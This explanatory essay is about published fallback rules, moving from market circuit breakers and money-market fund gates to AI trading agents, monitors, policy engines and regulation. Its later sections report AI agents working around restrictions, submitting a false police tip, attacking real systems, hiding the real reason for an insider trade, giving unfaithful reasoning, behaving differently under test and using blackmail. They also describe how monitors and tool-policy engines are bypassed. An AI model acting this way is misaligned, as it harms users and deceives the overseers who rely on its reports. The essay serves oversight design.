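China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. On the first day, the index reached 5% early in the afternoon and 7% within minutes of the restart. On 7 January it passed both thresholds in the first half hour, and trading was halted for most of that time. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Hui Chen, who teaches at MIT Sloan, said it "was clearly not a successful experiment", and the regulator's spokesman conceded that it had had a magnet effect.

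The design gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly. After the first halt, a further drop of only two percentage points in the index would stop them from selling until the next day. In the United States, the second threshold is six points beyond the first and brings only another fifteen-minute pause. The US index never reached that second threshold in March 2020.

Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also judged the halts of 4 and 7 January a failure. But two days are not much evidence, and investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was falling, new manufacturing figures were weak, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the breaker.

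Larger studies disagree. A common difficulty is that a price near its limit has usually been moving fast already and may keep moving for the same reason.

| Study | Market | What happens at the limit | Magnet effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) | Taiwanese shares | No trades beyond the limit that day | Yes towards the upper limit, weak towards the lower |
| Abad and Pascual (2007) | Spanish shares | A short auction, then normal trading | No |
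| Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) | Japanese index futures in Osaka | Traders can still use a similar contract in Singapore | No |

Chen and colleagues also report that their data support the model. In the two studies that found no magnet effect, traders could soon trade again or go elsewhere once prices hit the limit. In Taiwan, they could be stuck until the next day, as in China. The pattern fits the idea that fear of being locked in causes the rush, but with so few studies it could be a coincidence. The Osaka traders did move to Singapore as prices neared the limit. Subrahmanyam had predicted that under a rule that halts two markets together, traders would make a similar move to the smaller market and prices there would become more volatile.

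### Money-market funds and the 30% threshold

Money-market funds lend for short periods to governments, banks and companies, and many businesses use them like bank accounts. From 2016, US rules gave most funds that lend to companies, known as prime funds, something close to a declared fallback. If a fund could turn less than 30% of its assets into cash within a week (its "weekly liquid assets"), its board could charge investors a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals, or block withdrawals for up to ten business days (a "gate"). The fund also had to publish this percentage every day, so investors could see when it was nearing 30%.

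Withdrawals can use up the margin surprisingly fast. Take a fund with $100 million, of which $35 million is liquid, and suppose it pays every withdrawal from its liquid assets. After withdrawals of x million dollars, the liquid share is

(35 − x) / (100 − x)

The liquid share of the fund reaches 30% when 35 − x = 30 − 0.3x, so x = 5 / 0.7, or about 7.1. If investors take out just over 7% of the fund, those who remain may be locked in. A fund that starts with 40% liquid assets can pay out about 14% before it reaches the threshold.

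A company with $1 million in the fund would lose $500 in interest by moving the money elsewhere for a month. Being locked in for ten days would cost it $10,000, because it would have to borrow to pay its staff. It should therefore leave as soon as it thinks the chance of a gate is above 5%. Its departure lowers the liquid share and raises the chance of a gate for everyone else.

In March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional prime funds within two weeks. At that average pace, the fund in the example would have reached the 30% threshold on the third business day. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021) that investors left faster as a fund's liquid share approached the threshold, and concluded that the possibility of gates and fees had made the run worse. The run ended after the Federal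 Reserve offered support, and no fund imposed a gate or a fee.

The gates were probably not the only cause, since investors have good reason to leave a fund that is short of cash even if it cannot lock them in. Still, this is the clearest evidence against a published trigger in any market. The rule encouraged a run because the threshold was precise, the public could see each day how close a fund was to it, and investors could avoid the penalty by leaving first. The rule also led some managers to sell harder-to-sell assets to stay above 30%, instead of using the cash they had set aside for such a crisis.

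In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission abolished the gates and the link between liquid assets and fees. It also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting the withdrawals is very small. This trigger is still published, and investors who leave a day earlier can still avoid the fee, but joining a rush no longer lets them escape the cost, because those who leave that day pay the fee.

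### People who know that a car will stop

Publishing a fallback can also affect agents outside finance. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) compares crossing the road to a game of chicken. A pedestrian usually waits for a car because the driver might be drunk, distracted or aggressive. If everyone knows that driverless cars always stop, pedestrians can step out whenever they like, and the cars may move slowly through a busy city.

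In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet of a robotaxi would immobilise it, and they posted a video encouraging others to try. The companies had not published the trigger, but people discovered it by watching the cars, as they will with any agent that works in public. A maker gains little by hiding a fallback that anyone can easily test. The maker can instead make the trigger harder to set off, or get the car moving again quickly once staff have checked the cameras.

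Someone could try the same trick on a travel agent's software. If the software stops buying when a third of the flights on a route disappear, an attacker could try to hold enough seats to trigger that rule. This would be pointless unless many travellers' agents used the same rule and the attacker wanted them to stop buying. The risk in each case depends on how much an outsider could gain by triggering the fallback and how much it would cost.

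### Europe's dispute over what exchanges publish

US exchanges publish their market-wide circuit-breaker thresholds to the exact percentage. Guillaumie and colleagues found that only about half of European exchanges published theirs in 2016. The EU has since tried to agree on a common minimum. The latest proposal is a draft standard on circuit breakers in the *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap*, which ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, sent to the European Commission on 10 April 2025.

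| Information | Public | Supervisors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of breaker, with examples of what sets it off | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it halts trading, changes the way shares trade or rejects orders | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum length of a halt | Yes | Yes |
| Price band outside which the exchange rejects orders | Yes | In general terms |
| Reference price from which the exchange measures a move | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
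| Exact price move that starts a halt | Not required | On request, in the exchange's records |
| How the exchange chose its settings | Not required | Yes, once a year |
| Main events that set off breakers in the past year | Not required | Optional |

Exchanges must also warn the public if they might change some settings when market conditions change.

ESMA first proposed that exchanges publish, at least once a year, information on when their circuit breakers had taken effect. Several unnamed respondents to its consultation objected that the public might misread detailed figures and lose confidence in the market. Some suggested that traders could use such details for manipulation. ESMA dropped the requirement and moved the information to the supervisors' form.

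The published position of the exchanges' federation is milder. FESE (2024) supported more transparency about circuit breakers but opposed more detailed instructions from ESMA on what to disclose. It wanted each exchange to decide whether to publish further settings.

The fear of manipulation is easier to understand when exchanges publish thresholds than when they publish the number of past halts. A speculator who knows that a halt begins at an 8% fall knows how far to push the price, but learns much less from knowing there were forty halts in the past year. That number would help an ordinary investor judge how often to expect a halt. The exchanges could have addressed most of the objection by publishing the figures some months late.

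Leaving out the exact threshold also protects less than it seems to, because a trading firm that records every price can see the level at which each past halt began. Small investors cannot easily do this, so the threshold stays hidden only from the public.

The draft has been slow to become law. In October 2025 the Commission postponed many financial rules until at least October 2027, but not the circuit-breaker standard, according to CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFIR and MiFID II review* also lists the standard as not delayed. In February 2026 the Commission adopted another part of ESMA's package, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026), which covers limits on certain trades but not circuit breakers. Until the circuit-breaker standard is adopted and takes effect,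 ESMA's earlier rules and guidelines apply.

### What to publish in full

Exchanges and funds have to tell everyone the same thing, but a firm that runs agents can avoid much of the problem by telling each client something that the public does not know. For each part of the declaration, it can ask whether an outsider could profit from the exact figure and whether a user needs that figure to prepare.

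| Part of the declaration | What to tell the public | What to tell the client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger for a halt | The exact figure, if clients can still trade by other means | The same |
| Trigger for a sale | A range, if the combined sales could move the price | The client's own threshold |
| Action | Whether the agent halts, defers or sells, and the rough total it might sell | The amount and timing for the client's account |
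| State things are left in | Everything | The same, with the client's own figures |
| Notice | Everything except personal contacts | Who will hear, and how |
| Resume condition | Who must agree; a range for any price at which agents buy back | The client's own buy-back level |
| Known exceptions | Everything that affects what users can rely on | The same |

The size of the combined sale determines whether the policy needs to give a range instead of an exact threshold. Suppose 50,000 clients each have an agent that will sell $10,000 of shares after the same fall, for a total of $500 million. If the sales are spread across the largest US companies, whose shares trade hundreds of billions of dollars a day, few traders would find it worthwhile to exploit them. If all the clients hold one small fund that trades $50 million a day, the agents would need to sell ten days' worth of normal volume,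 and publishing an exact threshold would invite other traders to exploit the sales.

In the sample declaration, the trigger of a 5% fall in the S&P 500 can stay public. Few traders could push the whole index down that far on purpose, and they would gain little because the agent only stops. The firm can also publish the rule that the agent starts selling when a loan reaches 40% of the value of a client's shares, because clients have borrowed different amounts and their agents will sell at different prices. But it should not publish how much its clients have borrowed at each level, since a speculator could use those figures to calculate at which prices the selling will be heaviest.

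Kohli's varied thresholds suit this arrangement because the firm can publish the range and tell each client only their own figure. Other investors can learn from the published range that such sales follow a rule, and this information made prices steadier in Gennotte and Leland's model. A speculator who opened ten accounts would learn ten thresholds, but not those of the other clients.

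## Whether the agent does what was declared

The fifth premise is that the agent will do what its maker declared. A declaration such as "The agent stops if the index falls 5%" may look the same to users whether software outside the model enforces the fallback or the maker relies on the model to stop by itself. The promise is much easier to keep when stopping doesn't depend on the model.

### A simple controller in reserve

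Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, a way to use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. A much simpler controller, whose behavior engineers have checked mathematically, stands by, and a monitor switches between the two. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls had a backup based on those of the older 747. The safety controller of Musau and colleagues, with its switching logic, uses the same design.

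The monitor does not have to judge whether the clever controller's plan is a good one. It only has to know from which conditions the simple controller can still reach safety. For an account that trades with borrowed money, it could work like this:

1. A client has $10,000 of their own money in the account, and the firm promises that this will not fall below $8,000. The simple controller is a program that sells all the shares and repays the loan.
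2. The engineers assume that prices will never fall more than 2% between one check and the end of the sale.
3. The agent holds $30,000 of shares, so the client could lose $600 before the sale is complete. The monitor must take over when the client's money is down to $8,600.
4. If the agent asks to buy another $10,000 of shares, the possible loss rises to $800. The monitor allows the purchase only if the client would still have more than $8,800.

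The guaranteed minimum holds whether the agent performs well, makes mistakes or is controlled by a hacker, because the monitor keeps the agent out of any position from which the simple program could not recover.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor has correct prices and the power to cut the agent off, the simple program works, and the 2% is right. A sudden fall of 10% would cost the client $3,000 and leave them with $5,600. The engineers would have taken the 2% from past markets, and a regime change could make it wrong. They could assume 10% instead, but a client with $10,000 could then hold at most $20,000 of shares, and the agent would earn less in every calm year. Unless the road freezes, a car's stopping distance is more predictable than a market, so engineers who work on cars are in a better position.

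The Simplex design therefore requires users to trust a few assumptions about the world instead of the agent. These assumptions are short enough to publish, and a firm that promised the $8,000 floor should publish the 2% assumption next to it.

### Rules on what the agent may do

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, make a payment or read a file. A program that sits between the agent and its tools can check every call against a written policy. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an engine of this kind, built at Google. It works as follows:

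1. Before the agent starts, a separate language model turns the user's request into a policy. It reads only the request and the tools' documentation, so nobody can influence it by hiding instructions in an email or a web page.
2. The policy sets out which sequences of calls are allowed. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, the agent must first read the list of transactions. It may then pay only a sender and an amount on that list.
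3. The engine checks each call that the agent proposes. It runs the call if the policy allows it, and otherwise rejects it and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested the engine with four models and assumed that an attacker already had complete control of the agent. On short tasks, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks. On longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools that the agent needed for its work, they ruled out 62–85%, compared with 22–35% for a plain list of permitted tools. The agents still finished almost as many tasks as without the engine. Most of the attacks that got through depended on the content of a permitted action, such as false statements in a report the agent was supposed to write.

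A declared fallback should be easier to enforce than Sapien's policies. Much of Sapien's difficulty comes from writing a new policy for every request. This took 148 seconds on average for the longer tasks with one of the models, and the policy was sometimes too loose or too strict. A declared fallback, such as rejecting every order once the index is down 5%, uses the same rule every time, so engineers can write and test it months ahead. Checks that needed no AI judgement took Sapien less than a millisecond. FORGE, another engine that Tiffany and colleagues discuss, already relies on rules that people write by hand.

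Such an engine can only block an agent's actions, so it can enforce a halt or hold a payment until a person approves it. It cannot make the agent sell shares and repay a loan. If that is the declared fallback, an agent that does nothing breaks the promise without violating the engine's rules. The firm therefore needs a separate program to make the sale, like the simple controller in the Simplex design.

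A blocked agent also tends to try again. On the longer tasks, the agents got past 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry, usually because the refusal included an explanation of what was wrong with the call. Retrying is helpful in normal conditions, but in some runs with the plain list of tools, agents that believed they needed a missing tool kept trying until they reached a limit of 200 attempts. An agent that treats a halt as another error message will keep looking for a way around it, so the firm should end the agent's task when the fallback begins.

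Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this in its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that try to break out of a testing environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a halt followed by a deferral, and the model being tested has no part in either. The response to an alarm is certain, but the classifier is itself a trained program, so it can miss attempts or raise false alarms.

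All of these designs fail if the agent has another way to act. Tiffany and colleagues assume that every call passes through the engine and that every tool behaves as its documentation describes. A regime change can break the second assumption, for example if a price feed keeps returning old prices as if they were new. A tool that runs any code the agent writes is hard to control, because the engine cannot determine what the code will do. The safest place to enforce a trading halt is therefore the broker's system, which can refuse orders however the agent sends them.

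### Why training is a looser guarantee

A developer may prefer to train the model to follow the fallback, because written rules cannot cover every task and a model can recognise a good stopping point that no engineer thought of. But training only shapes what a model does in the situations it meets during training, so its behaviour in other situations depends partly on chance.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that models with similar test results can perform differently when conditions change. They trained groups of models that were identical except for the random numbers used at the start. In one experiment, models that looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina did about equally well on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures from a type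 of camera that was missing from the training data. A hospital could not have used the ordinary test results to decide which model to choose. Similarly, two versions of a trading agent could pass every test in calm markets, but only one might stop in a crash.

A model can also learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the agent ran past the coin to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training. The mistake became much rarer when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

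A maker could easily make the same mistake with a fallback. Suppose it trains an agent to stop in crashes, using replays of 1987, 2008 and 2020. In each replay, prices plunge and the word "crash" is all over the headlines. An agent that has learned to stop when prices plunge will pass every replay, but so will one that has learned to stop when it reads "crash". If a real crash then begins before anyone has written about it, only the first agent will stop. The maker could apply Langosco's remedy by adding replays without headlines, and others with alarming headlines and steady prices, but this only works for clues the maker has thought to separate.

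### What developers write about unforeseen situations

Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. These documents are the closest thing to a declaration that covers the model itself, and they vary in how much they leave to the model's judgement.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in September 2025, puts most weight on agreeing on limits beforehand. An agent should work within a scope the user has approved, which specifies acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval. Each scope must also have a "shutdown timer", a time after which the agent must stop unless someone renews its permission. The timer is useful when conditions change abruptly because it does not depend on the agent noticing the change.

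Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules", because rules often fail to cover a situation that arises. But it gives firm guidance for an agent that runs into an obstacle during a long task, such as a refused permission. The agent should be wary of concluding that a safeguard does not apply to its case, and it is much better to report that the task cannot be done than to get round the safeguard.

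Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. According to THE Journal's report that month, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is the plainest of the three positions and the easiest to test, since an auditor can give the model a task that is impossible within the rules and see whether it gives up. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

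None of these documents could serve as a declared fallback for a particular agent. They set no trigger that a user could check, and they apply to everything from homework to banking. They also state what the developer is aiming for. A firm that builds a trading agent on one of these models cannot promise its clients more than the model reliably does.

### Working around instead of stopping

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites and servers that it should not have done. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction, such as a limit on one of its tools or a paywall, and found a way around it instead of stopping.

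*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes an incident in which the model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". This was the simplest kind of missed halt, since the stopping point was clear and conditions were normal. In the incident in the headline, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the police, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a murder.

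Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. They also come without a count of the times Claude met a restriction and stopped as it should, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025, older than the current constitution. Still, the obstacles were minor ones that agents meet every day, and in a regime change an agent may meet a dozen at once, as prices go missing, orders are rejected and websites time out. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that was told only that something was "not found" and went on to collect the site owner's contact details and send unsolicited emails.

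More serious incidents had come to light earlier in the year, when models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. When Anthropic's September assessment changed the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and went ahead anyway. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, and models did try to stop the task in some of the incidents. But agents are commonly told to finish a task, and models in the AGENTABSTAIN tests also often carried on after a warning.

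### Asking the agent what it would do

If a firm checks a trained fallback by asking the agent, "What will you do if the market falls 10% in an hour?", the answer will probably be sensible, but it is poor evidence of what the agent will do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied an incident in its own testing in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. When the researchers asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. It could evidently recognise the harm, but this did not determine what it did during the task.

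Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) made a broader comparison in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They asked models how much they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that did or did not fit those values, in scenarios covering twelve countries and eleven topics. The chosen actions often did not match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied by model. The models only picked actions from a list and did not carry them out, so the experiment may understate the gap for an agent with real tools.

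The agent's explanations after the event are no safer to rely on. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 trade for a simulated company that was doing badly. Its manager had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable, but when the model received an insider tip about a merger, it often traded on it. In its reports to the manager, it consistently hid the real reason for the trade and cited things like market trends instead.

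GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers designed the situation to put it under pressure. Later work has found a subtler form of the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. An investor who asks why the agent sold may likewise get a plausible explanation that leaves out the actual reason.

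Firms also use this written reasoning to catch misbehaviour as it happens, often by having a second model read it. That may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For a declared fallback, the better record is a log, kept outside the model, of the prices at each moment, the rule that applied and the orders the agent sent.

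### Testing by drill

Since asking is not enough, the firm has to put the agent through simulated shocks and watch. How much can it conclude if the agent never fails? Suppose the agent really fails in a share p of such shocks. The chance that it gets through n independent drills without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 drills would be about 4.9%, and higher failure rates would make a clean record even less likely. A clean record therefore supports a failure rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. When no drill fails, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of drills, so the firm would need about 3,000 drills without a failure to support a rate below 0.1%. A single failure in 300 drills raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

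But the calculation applies only to shocks like those in the drills, and 300 similar drills can easily provide less evidence than 300 varied ones. Replaying the morning of 9 March 2020 three hundred times mostly shows that the agent can cope with that morning. The table shows what the firm can conclude from a clean record if it runs 30 drills for each of ten kinds of shock, such as a price crash, a dead price feed or a closed exchange.

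| Question | Drills that count | Highest failure rate still plausible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often does it fail in shocks like these, mixed in the same proportions? | 300 | 1% |
| How often does it fail in one particular kind, such as a dead feed? | 30 | 9.5% |
| How likely is it to fail in an eleventh kind? | 10 | 26% |

The last row assumes that the agent either copes with a kind of shock or doesn't, and that the ten kinds are a random sample of those that will occur. The second assumption is generous, because firms can only drill the shocks they have thought of. For a true regime change, 26% is therefore closer to the right figure than 1%, and may still be too low.

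#### When the model suspects a test

Drills are also less reliable if the model is responsible for the fallback, since it may behave well because it has worked out that it is in a drill. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

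Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of the 300 drills, and the firm can learn nothing from those drills about how it would behave in a real crash. That leaves 12 drills, which support a failure rate below 22% if all of them are clean. This is a worst case, because an agent can suspect a test without being sure of it. AISI's 96% figure also comes from tests of misbehaviour, not from market simulations.

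It is also unclear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic experiment with an invented company, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Mythos 5, however, kept attacking when the evidence pointed to a real target. In its documentation for Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to publish full results for three extreme scenarios. The model had remarked so often that it was being tested that the company did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations.

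Developers can make drills more convincing by using realistic data and tool responses, since small inconsistencies reveal that a drill is a test. The most realistic drill uses the real internet, but that access allowed Haiku 4.5 to send its tip to the police. After the October report, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such accidents but also makes the tests easier to recognise.

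Fallbacks outside the model avoid most of this trouble. A program that rejects orders once the index is down 5% responds the same way whether or not the index is real. Testers can also check the program without relying on the model, by sending it thousands of forbidden orders an hour and seeing whether any get through. Tiffany and colleagues did much the same when they assumed that an attacker controlled the agent. The firm could also halt the real accounts of a few volunteers for ten minutes on a quiet day to see whether the orders stop and the text messages arrive. This would not show whether both would still happen in a crash, when every client's agent halts at once.

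### When the model changes

A clean record applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. Developers replace their models every few months, and D'Amour's experiment suggests that even retraining the same model on the same data could change how it behaves in a shock. The AGENTABSTAIN tests of GPT-5 and DeepSeek models showed that newer versions are not always better at stopping. Changing the model can also change how software that depends on it performs. On the same 20 tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 85% of attacks when Claude Opus 5 wrote them and 62.5% when Claude Sonnet 5 did.

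Sometimes the model changes in the middle of a conversation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system passed some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model and notified the user, which was a small declared fallback. According to Fortune (2026), Fable still answered requests about developing advanced AI, but Anthropic deliberately limited how useful the answers were and did not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company apologised after researchers protested and promised to make the restriction visible.

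Few trading agents would have run into either restriction. But if a firm builds on another company's model, a weaker or deliberately weakened model could end up handling its clients' money when conditions change abruptly, without having been tested in the firm's drills. The firm should ask the supplier what triggers such a switch and run the drills on the substitute as well.

If the fallback depends on the model, the declaration should name the version it applies to, and the firm should repeat the drills before each update reaches clients, which is affordable if the drills are simulated. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed the drills, the firm has to pause the agent or tell clients that the promise no longer holds. If separate code carries out the fallback, the firm can change models without changing the promise, and need only retest whether the new model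 can bypass the code.

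## What laws require and what agents now disclose

No major financial or AI law requires a firm to publish a complete fallback policy for its agent, though a firm is free to do so. Several rules require part of one. The closest in wording is guidance that SEC staff issued in February 2017, eight months after the Betterment pause.

### The SEC staff's suggestion

In guidance for robo-advisers, including automated tools that traditional advisers offer, SEC staff suggested that firms describe when they might override the algorithm. A summary by the law firm Dechert, *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017), quotes the staff's example that the adviser "might halt trading or take other temporary defensive measures in stressed market conditions". Another example is a warning that the algorithm may not address prolonged changes in market conditions, which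 is close to describing a regime change.

The staff also suggested showing key disclosures before a client signs up, using pop-up boxes for the important ones, and making sure they display properly on a phone. Firms could also adopt procedures for telling clients about code changes that might materially affect their portfolios.

None of this is binding, and the SEC (2017) called the contents "suggestions". But robo-advisers are fiduciaries and must have compliance procedures, so Dechert warned firms that the guidance might show what the SEC's staff expected of them. A firm could copy the staff's example word for word and still tell clients very little, because the example has no trigger, maximum length, promise of notice or condition for restarting.

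*SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, disputed the wording. It argued that robo-advisers do not "halt trading"; they decide when to place a client's orders, like any other adviser with discretion over an account. The correction is fair, since a share keeps trading whatever one adviser does, but it makes little difference to clients who want to sell that morning and can do so only through the adviser.

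Dechert objected that firms would struggle to disclose more than generalities about their algorithms, especially those bought from suppliers with trade secrets to protect. That is a real difficulty when disclosing how an algorithm picks investments, but a firm can reveal that its agent stops after a 5% fall without revealing how it chooses shares. Dechert also feared that regulators would hold automated advice to a higher standard simply because it leaves an audit trail and human judgement does not. But the trail helps a firm that has declared a fallback, because the firm can use it to prove that its agent stopped on time.

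SEC examiners later inspected a range of firms that gave automated advice, and nearly all received a deficiency letter, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Most had inadequate compliance programmes. Some had no procedures for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended, or whether they rebalanced portfolios as disclosed. The examiners listed "coding insufficient to address unforeseen or unusual market conditions" among the errors that poor oversight made more likely. More than half of the firms used wording meant to limit their liability (hedge clauses) that could conflict with their duty to clients.

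The examiners did not say how many firms had code that was unready for unusual markets. They found some good practice at most firms, which restricted who could change the code and gave compliance staff advance notice of substantive changes or overrides, though clients had no right to the same notice.

### Binding rules and voluntary standards

Two binding rules from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, come closer. Rule 4370 requires brokers to keep a written plan for emergencies and significant business disruptions. They must tell customers how the plan addresses such disruptions and how they intend to respond to events of varying scope. They must provide this disclosure in writing when a customer opens an account, post it on their website, and mail it on request. But the plan covers the broker's own business, so a broker can comply without mentioning a customer's AI agent.

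Rule 2264 covers accounts that trade with borrowed money. Before or when a private customer opens one, the broker must warn them that it can force the sale of their assets without contacting them, and that they have no right to choose which assets it sells or to get more time. It must repeat the warning every year. The rule doesn't oblige the broker to sell at any particular point, and the sale protects the lender. Still, the rule shows that a regulator can require a few plain sentences about an unpleasant automatic action.

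EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have something closer to a kill switch. They must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues, which amounts to a halt. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Neither rule requires the firm to tell its clients where the limits are.

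The EU's AI Act has three relevant articles, all for "high-risk" systems:

- Article 13 requires instructions for use, which must cover foreseeable risks and the measures for human oversight.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee, including a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires robustness against errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it.

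The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses the Act lists and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even once in force, the duties would affect few of the agents discussed here. The list includes credit scoring but not trading shares or booking travel, and cars mostly come under separate vehicle laws. The instructions also go to the "deployer", which excludes people who use a system for private purposes.

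The rules for cars are the most specific about the fallback. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. When such a system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The regulation also requires warnings inside the car at both steps. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took 26 seconds to take over, so the car might start slowing down before some drivers were ready. Broader UN rules on automated driving, adopted in 2026, rely more on a safety case, the maker's documented argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

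The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published two relevant voluntary standards. IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups of people. For users, the lower levels include a description with example scenarios, then interactive training in which users can rehearse. At higher levels, the system can explain what it has just done and answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation. For a language-model agent, the rehearsal is probably more useful than the answers, because models' statements predict their actions poorly. IEEE 7009 (2024) covers how to design and test fail-safe mechanisms.

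| Rule or standard | Binding? | Requires a fallback? | Requires telling users beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC staff guidance | No | No | Suggested |
| FINRA Rule 4370 | Yes | A plan for disruptions to the broker | Yes |
| FINRA Rule 2264 | Yes | No | Yes, about forced sales |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | A way to stop safely | Deployers, but not private users |
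| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Yes | Yes, cancelling orders | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Yes | Mainly warnings at the time |
| IEEE 7001 | No | No | Yes, at the level the maker adopts |
| IEEE 7009 | No | Yes | Not its main subject |

A maker that followed all of these rules would have a good fallback and would regularly explain itself. But they apply to different firms and products, and a broker that lets customers connect their own agents can avoid most of them.

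### The brokerage agents of 2026

The US brokerage app Robinhood announced on 27 May 2026 that customers could connect AI agents to a dedicated account. Agents could trade only shares at first, with options, cryptocurrency, futures and event contracts to follow, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. Since then, about 200,000 customers have opened these accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion, Finder reports. That is roughly $8,000 of trades per account, too little for the agents to move the whole market even if they all acted together.

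The agent can be Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or another model that supports the connection. It can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but trade in only one. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for checking prices and for simulating, placing and cancelling orders. An agent could cancel orders as part of a halt, but only if the customer or the model's maker has arranged for that.

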